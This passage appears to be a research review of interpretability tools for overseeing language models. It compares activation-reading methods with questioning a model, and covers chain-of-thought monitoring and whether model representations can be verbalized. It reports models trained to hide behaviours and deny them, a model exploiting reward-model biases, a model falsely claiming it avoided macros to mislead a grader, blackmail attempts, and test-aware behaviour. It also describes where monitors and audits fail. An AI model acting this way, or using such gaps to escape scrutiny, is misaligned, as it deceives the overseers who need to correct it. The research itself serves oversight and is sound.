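When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean course that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university, which is less likely to be false but tells an overseer less.

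Adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training, worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness. However, the scoring instructions neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the NLA's descriptions became more accurate about the inner state, which is what an overseer most wants to know about.

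Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more input. The original design reads an activation from one layer. For some models that concealed a secret word, the NLA named the word more often when the activation came from an earlier layer. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on those models. Adding a summary of the activations at earlier positions helped the NLA date old books. With all three changes, the new NLA beat the ordinary one on most of their tests.

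The new design did no better at showing why a model gave a wrong answer, which matters a good deal in audits. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Sometimes Qwen gave the wrong answer because of the mark, and sometimes it would have given it anyway. Bazzani and Mossing could tell which by removing the mark and asking again. A judge then had to work out which was the case from a description of Qwen's activation at the mark. Neither the new design nor more than 100 rounds of training improved the judge's score. The activation may not contain much information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

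Longer training made some results worse. In one test, Qwen had to answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and a judge checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. Scores on this test and on a book-dating test rose during the first 100 rounds and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. Naming a method may improve reconstruction less than repeating details of the problem. Even a high score would be weak evidence that the NLA had found Qwen's reasoning, because a verbalizer that had recovered the problem and the answer could work out a plausible method by itself.

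In another of their experiments, an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text word for word, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its fraction of variance explained was about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached 0.64. A developer who judged the tool only by its reconstructions could easily overestimate how much it reveals.

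### Editing a description to change behaviour

The best evidence in favour of NLAs comes from experiments that don't depend on taking the descriptions at their word. In the couplet about the carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before Claude wrote the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's own activation h at that position:

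h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the attempts produced the intended new rhyme. Some of the others were garbled.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made Claude more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and applied the difference as before. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original setup through Anthropic's public interface.

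These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edit to the description into a change in the activation that has roughly the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because adding "mouse minus rabbit" might push Claude towards mice even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier research had located the planning.

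Šekrst and Geld interpret the experiment with numbers more modestly. They suggest that the altered activation may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that the activation influences the choice, but not whether it contains a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

### Comparing descriptions with other evidence

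Other methods have confirmed some findings. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active when Claude read the problem. The faulty training data behind the unexpected Russian replies also supported what the descriptions had suggested. NLA claims generally agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders found, although the claims were often more specific, which made precise comparison hard.

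Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate explanations, then testing those explanations with other methods. This saves effort if the descriptions correctly suggest where to look, because a team then has to make one attribution graph instead of many. But the team still has to do the slower testing before it can rely on an explanation.

A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm, so the researchers checked whether the NLA's readings rose and fell when they should. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, the NLA flagged two, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Shifting the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the readings in the same direction. Rewriting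 the prompts to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all 11 evaluations tried, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld reply that all of this would also happen if the NLA were detecting artificial-looking prompts or the format of a well-known benchmark. Some of the descriptions that counted as signs of suspicion fit this explanation. One mentioned only that a transcript was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks. A model might recognise that format without concluding that someone is testing its behaviour.

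Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the readings as a way to compare conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. A safety team could reasonably use the readings to choose the less suspicious of two versions of the Kyle scenario. If the team wanted to know what the model had concluded in one transcript, a description that mentioned a test would be a reason to investigate further.

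## Does access to internals tell overseers more than outputs do for the same effort?

A safety team with a week to investigate a model could spend it describing the model's activations and checking those descriptions, or it could question the model and read its answers. Researchers compare the two approaches on model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. They give an investigator one set of tools or the other and count how often it finds the behaviour. The investigator is usually a language model, so most of these studies measure how much internals help an AI auditor rather than a person.

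### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an investigator using a sparse autoencoder finds a model's hidden behaviour in 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may have contributed nothing, because the model's answers might have revealed the behaviour to anyone who asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. To avoid it, researchers need a second investigator who has the same transcripts and can ask the model as many questions, but doesn't have the tool. The difference between the two success rates, often called uplift, is the tool's value. Karvonen and colleagues also measure tools this way in their work on testing explanations with edited prompts.

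The advantage of white-box tools also depends on whether the model explains itself truthfully. These tools may add nothing when the model gives the real reason for a decision, but a false explanation may leave an investigator who relies on outputs worse off than one who never asked for it. A study that used only truthful models would therefore make white-box tools look useless, while using only models that give false explanations would probably overstate the tools' value.

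Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the uplift. Let D be the transcript of questions and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, together with X:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term contains the mutual information between the tool's output and the decision, given everything else the predictor has. If the explanation already determines every decision, the mutual information is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the limit isn't very restrictive, since about 0.007 bits allows an uplift of 5 percentage points. The limit also assumes predictors with unlimited computation, so a real investigator may benefit from a tool that only puts what the transcript already implies into a more convenient form.

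### Truthful, absent and misleading explanations

Each model in *Pando* makes yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten labelled fields. In one scenario the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The others are about buying a car and choosing a film. Zhong and colleagues generated random rules that depend on one to four of the fields, and trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow them. A third also learned to state the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give only the decision, and a third learned to give a confident reason based on irrelevant fields.

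Every investigator saw the same ten inputs with the model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. One investigator had no other information. Another also saw how the model continued when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, such as "yes, because". This technique is called prefilling. Each of the others received the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs. The average accuracies have margins of error of about two points:

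| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Similarity between activations and tokens | 73.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
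| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reason worked best when the reason was true, but when the reason was misleading, asking was slightly worse than not asking. Relevance patching did about equally well in all three conditions. Most of the other white-box tools made little difference.

Gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the numbers representing a field changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. Both indicate which fields the decision depends on. The logit lens decodes information whether or not the model uses it, so it mostly indicates which fields are in the input, which the investigator can already see. Zhong and colleagues checked this by analysing the scores each tool gave the fields. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the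 rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while the field's name accounted for 47%.

Relevance patching helped most when outputs were scarce. With three example decisions instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading. Better reasoning about the outputs also helped. Using only outputs, a simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees consistent with the ten decisions was 78.5% accurate on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. However, the program was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

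Some tools may have performed poorly partly because of how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of the models that had learned only to answer. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original Gemma's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule.

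### Better questions against better instruments

Real auditors can choose what to ask, which the investigators in *Pando* couldn't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows this. The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total.

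The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool set.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues added one of three black-box techniques: prefilling, having the model write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text outside any conversation. None of these helped when the investigator wrote the prompts itself. But when a second language model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with plain text.

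Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, success averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. For models that had learned from conversations, also with the weaker training, success was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

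The black-box techniques had an advantage on some of these models. A model that learned from documents about itself may well write something similar when asked to continue a plain text. Asking for such continuations succeeded 86.6% of the time on the group where the white-box tools helped. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

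The budgets were equal only in how much the investigator could write, which was limited to 25,000 tokens. The limit did not count the output of the investigator's tools, so it left out the work of the second language model and of the activation oracle, which answered five questions about every token in 50 prompts. The study therefore shows what helps an investigator with limited time, but it is weaker evidence about which method takes less computation overall.

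Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder raised success from 1 in 16 investigations to 8 in 16. The activation oracle reached 14 in 16, and two of the black-box techniques reached 15. A more capable investigator might get more from the white-box tools, but it might also get more from the black-box ones by asking better questions.

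### Secrets that a model won't tell

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use a model's internals with methods that use only its outputs, on three kinds of secret. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. A third followed an encoded instruction but refused to reveal it. A smaller language model had to guess each secret from a single exchange and the output of one method.

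On ordinary prompts, where the answers contained clues, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the guesser in most cases. They gave almost no help on the original model, which had no secret, so the improvement came from what the models had learned.

The researchers then asked the models for their secrets directly. Black-box methods worked best for the gender and the encoded instruction. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words like "My secret is:", or the start of a user message confirming a guess, and let the model finish. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for both secrets. White-box tools did better than asking alone but worse than these black-box methods. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word. The black-box methods worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, probably because training had mainly suppressed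 the English word.

White-box tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. The secret is then in the weights but often not in the activations, and when it isn't, tools that read activations can't find it. An overseer may learn more by reading activations while the model is using the information than while it is refusing to discuss it.

In an earlier draft, white-box methods had worked much better on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models almost entirely on conversations about the word, which left unusually strong traces of it throughout their activations. When they added ten times as many unrelated examples to the training data, the advantage disappeared.

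Activation oracles did better on the revised models. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the oracles, report 21% accuracy on the secret word and 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box methods. The oracles beat the best black-box method on the secret word and the user's gender, but prefilling still seems to be well ahead on the encoded instruction. In a fourth task, the oracle had to help an auditor work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. It did about as well as an existing white-box method, and both did slightly better than black-box methods.

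When a model does not withhold information, asking it questions can be far more effective than reading its activations. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models named the right food, sport or other detail about 14% of the time, while the models themselves answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy. The team also found that an oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but simple prompting detected this well too.

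### When the written reasoning names the bias

Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic fault, in which a patient's gender, age or race influences a model's medical answers. Some of their models, for example, tended to choose lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the models only on which answer to choose, so they had not scripted any reasoning the models wrote when later asked to think step by step.

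The auditor, another language model, saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to investigate. Reading a white-box tool's output used two turns, which left fewer for questions. This is closer to the choice a real team faces than a comparison in which the tool uses no turns.

Across 163 models, the best predictor of an auditor's success without white-box tools was how often a model's reasoning openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer (correlation 0.79). If a model writes that it is choosing a lower dose because the patient is Asian, an auditor has little need to see its activations. Adding white-box tools gave mixed results. All three tools helped with racial bias, but on age bias, pushing the model's activations toward honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

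An overseer can't calculate this rate without already knowing the bias. But reading a sample of the reasoning takes little effort and may reveal the bias immediately. If it doesn't, the overseer still doesn't know whether the model is unbiased or leaves the bias out of its reasoning.

### Finding a hidden motive

The strongest result in favour of internals comes from an audit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran with NLAs. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, which all had the same cause. The model had learned from invented documents, including a supposed Oxford study, that reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) have 52 particular biases. It had then learned to exploit most of them and to hide this.

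To succeed, the auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to show that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In both conditions, the agent had no access to the training data that gave the model its motive.

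In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, generated descriptions of the activations in the reply, and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward model bias. The NLA's own training did not include the Oxford documents, but it began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them, so it may have been unusually good at recognising this idea.

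The comparison also depends on the grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the grading instructions from earlier work on the same model gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so they changed them. They adjusted the grader to agree with their own judgement of 22 reports and then applied it to every audit. The change seems reasonable, since the question is what information the model contains, but it favours auditors with access to internals.

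Even with an NLA, most audits failed. A team could run several, because an AI auditor can start again without remembering the last attempt. If attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one success 72–80% of the time with an NLA, compared with at most 26% without. But the team would then have to work out which of ten mostly conflicting reports was right.

Auditors who could search the documents from the first stage of training didn't need the NLA, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in this setting. NLAs did help auditors who had the data from all stages, because those auditors tended to search the later stages, where the study didn't appear. NLAs didn't significantly increase how many odd habits auditors found in any setting. These habits show up in outputs,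 and the NLA was useful mainly for connecting them to a motive.

In a similar case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to write a script without macros, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. A careful reader of the script could see both the macro and the false statement. The NLA's descriptions added a possible reason, since they referred to misleading a grader.

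### Suspicions of being tested

Internals ought to be especially useful for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test during the tests for destructive actions. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts in only one of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the blackmail test.

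The percentages depend heavily on the number of descriptions, since one suspicious description among the 50 was enough to count a transcript. Suppose each description had a 0.6% chance of showing suspicion, independently of the others. Then 26% of transcripts would count:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^50 ≈ 0.26

For the same model, the figure would be 6% with 10 tokens per transcript and 70% with 200. This is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

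The programming sessions by Anthropic staff are a closer match for programming problems than ordinary conversations are, and their rate was 4%. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, which is still below the rate for SWE-bench Verified.

A black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. This takes one short question, while the NLA writes about 25,000 tokens for each transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA: a model looking back over the whole transcript can notice clues that it missed at the time, and it may lie. Both reasons are sensible, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods, so it is unknown how much an NLA adds to a simple question when the model is honest.

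### The state of the chain of thought

For most overseers, the practical alternative to reading activations is reading the chain of thought, and how well this works depends on the task. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) discusses *MonitorBench*, a test that gives models hidden cues and checks whether a monitor can detect them. Monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition also shaped the steps leading up to it. A model that only changes its answer at the end may leave very little evidence in its reasoning.

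*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares how well monitors and a probe on activations detect whether a model relied on a hint added to a question. In maths, relying on the hint left a visible mismatch in the working, so monitors that read the reasoning could match the probe, and access to internals added little.

The paper also studies models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. These models have no readable chain of thought unless another tool turns the numbers into text. After training on this converted text, monitors caught up in maths but not in question answering. If developers adopt this kind of reasoning, overseers would lose the low-effort option of reading the chain of thought, and converting the numbers to text would restore only part of it.

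Even ordinary chains of thought may be becoming less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues had argued that transformers must write out some of their reasoning to do hard tasks, so this safeguard weakens as models become able to do more tasks without writing anything down.

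Outsiders may not be able to see a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its reasoning models' reasoning. Google shows the full reasoning in one product but doesn't provide it to programs that use its models, and Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. A summary can omit the sentence an auditor needs. The same paper describes monitoring of internal activations as still at the research stage, so an auditor who loses access to the reasoning can't just switch to activations, which would also require even more access.

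### Human effort and AI effort

Sheshadri and colleagues used AI auditors to run about 11,600 investigations. Even at an hour each, these would have taken a person almost six years of full-time work. AI auditors make comparisons like this possible, but because studies rely on them, hardly anyone has measured how much internals help people.

The few contests with human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Such contests are hard to repeat because participants know the answer afterwards. People might also use white-box tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. For example, an experienced programmer who saw features for competitive programming formats might well have thought to check how the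 model handled tests.

When an AI auditor investigates a model, people read only its conclusions, which in *AuditBench* are ten guesses per investigation. They also have to prepare the tools and check those conclusions. Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering before their investigator could use sparse autoencoders or activation oracles, and they tuned their tools on 12 models whose behaviours they knew. A team with an unfamiliar model can reuse that work only if its model is similar enough.

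An auditor's conclusion is easy to check when it is about behaviour. If the auditor reports that a model flatters everyone, a person can ask the model what it thinks of a few bad poems. Conclusions about a motive or an unspoken belief take much more effort to check. Access to internals has helped most with these questions, so white-box access saves people the least work where they have the most reason to want it.

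The evidence favours starting with outputs. Internals seldom tell an overseer more than a truthful explanation does, and a second language model that writes varied prompts can often draw the information out of a model that won't confess. Internals are more likely to be worth the extra effort when the model's text is missing or misleading, when the overseer wants to know why the model did something, and when the tool can show what the decision depended on. In the Kyle scenario, the team would first read the reasoning and ask the model about the test, then use an NLA on the transcripts where the model behaved well and wrote nothing about being tested. But all the success rates come from models that researchers deliberately altered, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that the uplift may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

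## Can everything a model represents be put in terms a person understands?

An overseer with full access to a model's activations may still find information that is hard to put into words. The model may use the information without having it in a form it can state. People may have no concept that matches it, or may need time to learn one. These obstacles are easy to confuse. For example, a model can track how many characters are on a line without having the number in a form it can state, though anyone would understand the number.

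### What a model is ready to say

People can describe an image that a sentence brings to mind, but not how their brains adjust their posture while they read it (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Global workspace theory, an influential account in neuroscience, explains this difference by proposing that many specialised processes work separately in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace they all share. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

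They began by looking for information that a model is ready to put into words. A small change to an activation at one layer changes the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the size of these effects. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions t and t′, where t′ is the same as t or later:

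J(k) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t)

Here h(k, t) is the residual stream after layer k at position t. Multiplying an activation by J(k) and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case where J(k) leaves the activation unchanged.

Because of the averaging, the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation would make the model more likely to say in many contexts, not just the current one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

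The lens often shows English words even when the text isn't in English. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed "big" in English, and replacing "big" with "long" inside the model changed the Chinese answer to match. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) found a similar pattern with the logit lens in Llama-3.1-70B. As the model continued a French sentence, nouns such as "lake" appeared in English in its intermediate layers, but other parts of speech did not. Models with less varied training data relied more on English.

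The Jacobian lens requires no labels and no second model. A version averaged over only ten prompts did better than the logit lens, and reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. But like the logit lens, it produces a separate list of words for every layer and position.

### A small part of the activation with a large effect

The lens associates each token with a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so mixing enough of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only mixtures of a few directions, usually at most 25, and call the set of such mixtures the J-space. The J-space held meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. In that range, about 25 token directions were active at a typical position, and they never explained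 more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would.

To find out whether such a small part matters, they ran two experiments. In one, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the other, it had to answer questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider. They took the model's representation of the sport or the middle step, split it into the part in the J-space and the rest, and swapped one part at a time for that of an alternative:

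| What the researchers swapped | Alternative among the top five answers (naming) | Answer changed to match (unstated step) |
|---|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part in the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of a typical representation's variance in the naming experiment and roughly 10–15% in the other experiment, but it had most of the effect on the answer. The last row shows that the rest of the representation affected the answer mostly because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space.

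The same method can help show whether a model silently believes it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a blackmail scenario like the one with Kyle, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. When they removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. In most runs the model still refused, on ethical grounds. Ordinary words therefore captured at least part of the model's suspicion in this scenario, and that suspicion affected what the model did.

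### Information that the model uses without being ready to say it

Other experiments found information that affects behaviour without passing through the J-space. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

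In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width. It broke the line in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping the directions for numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to 65.

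An overseer can therefore sometimes get such information by asking, because the question leads the model to convert the information into a form it can report. But the question also changes the activations, so if a model mentions a test only after someone asks about one, the overseer can't assume the idea was in the J-space beforehand. Even if the lens shows nothing about a test, the model may still be using information about it in another form.

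Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. When they removed the directions in enough layers, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Its accuracy on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working. A complicated new plan would therefore probably show up in the J-space or in the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might not show up in either if training had reinforced it until it became automatic.

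Much of what lies outside the J-space is easy for a person to understand. At most about 15% of the features in a sparse autoencoder aligned with the J-space. The others included features for the first digit of a page range in a citation, section headings in academic papers, and the variable that counts down in a loop. The J-space therefore marks the limit of what the model has ready to say, but people can use other tools to describe more of what it represents than the model can.

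### Is some information impossible to put into words?

The Jacobian lens misses some things because its vocabulary contains only single tokens. It could show "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 common words that recovered both in full. They also trained a pair of models to describe activations in short phrases. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the pair produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the model under study had replied. But the phrases explained only 31% of the variance, on a rescaled measure.

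A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. If "threat", "leverage" and "shutdown" appear at the same position, the model may be planning to threaten someone, or it may have recognised that someone else is making a threat. Some lists made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they failed to recognise.

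Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders, conjecture that activations may hold some information that can't be verbalized. The conjecture is interesting only if it concerns descriptions of a reasonable length that a person can follow, because anyone could trivially verbalize an activation by writing out its 10,000 numbers.

The descriptions miss 20–40% of the variance. Some of this could be information that can't be put in terms a person understands, but the descriptions could also be too short or the training insufficient. The explained part doesn't consist entirely of concepts that people now understand either, because a description can improve the reconstruction just by repeating nearby text.

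Developers could test the conjecture by allowing longer descriptions and more training until the reconstructions stopped improving. They could then remove from the model's activations whatever the descriptions still missed and see whether its behaviour changed. If it did, the model would be using information missing from the descriptions, though a better verbalizer might still put it into words.

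### The argument from counting

Even a perfect method for translating a model's representations would need human concepts to translate them into. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations.

Part of the case that some of what a model represents can't be put in terms a person understands is mathematical. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", picks out some of the states that the model's activations could be in at some point in the computation, and every subset of these states counts as a possible property. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem shows that the properties can't all be put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions can be, for example by length and then alphabetically, so some properties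 have no finite description. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible properties. Nearly all of these properties would take impossibly long to describe.

The same argument applies to a row of ten light switches. They have 2^10 = 1,024 settings, so there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, possible properties of the switches. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10^59 40-character descriptions. Almost every property of the switches therefore lacks a description of that length, but nobody would conclude that the switches hold information beyond human understanding.

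Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties they count are arbitrary and unused by the model. In their view, an internal structure represents something only if it reliably tracks a regularity and plays a part in the computation. They consider it an open empirical question whether any such representations lie beyond human concepts.

This requirement greatly weakens the argument. A trained network is a finite list of weights and a finite program, so any distinction it draws has a finite description, made up of the weights, the program and a rule for reading the result. The network can't be using properties that have no finite description.

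Such a description might consist of billions of numbers and mean nothing to a person, so xeno-representations could still exist. The important question is how many of the distinctions a model actually uses have a short description that people can understand, and counting every possible distinction doesn't help answer it.

Pierucci and colleagues' better argument is that researchers' methods favor familiar concepts. A probe needs labels for a property that someone has already thought of. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can find features without labels, but researchers tend to judge them by whether they can name the results. We should therefore expect researchers to keep finding familiar concepts, and this tells us little about what else a model contains. But language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which is a reason to expect a large overlap with human concepts.

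Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that leads listeners to expect a different ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might label it "expectation violation", but the network could be using a more exact category. If so, the label would be useful but would sometimes lead to wrong predictions.

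Not having a word for something doesn't prove that a person lacks the concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers use two words for each, but they can still see the difference and describe it.

### Would an overseer need to understand the distinction?

An overseer usually wants to know about outcomes that people can describe, such as whether a model will blackmail someone. If a distinction inside the model that people have no word for makes blackmail more likely, researchers can measure its effect without knowing what it means. Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first find a structure that recurs across many prompts, then change it and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They would repeat the test on new data, and only then ask whether the structure matches a human concept.

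Suppose a safety team found in this way that strengthening direction 417 made blackmail more common. It could set up an alarm for that direction without knowing what the direction represents. The alarm would work like a probe, but finding the direction could be laborious. If the team tested 10,000 directions, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter by accident, it would get about 500 false leads. Retesting those on new data would still leave about 25.

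A direction without a meaning is also less useful in unfamiliar situations. A team that knows that a model suspects it is being tested can guess that the model will behave differently once it believes nobody is watching. The team can't make similar guesses from direction 417, so it would have to test each new type of situation separately.

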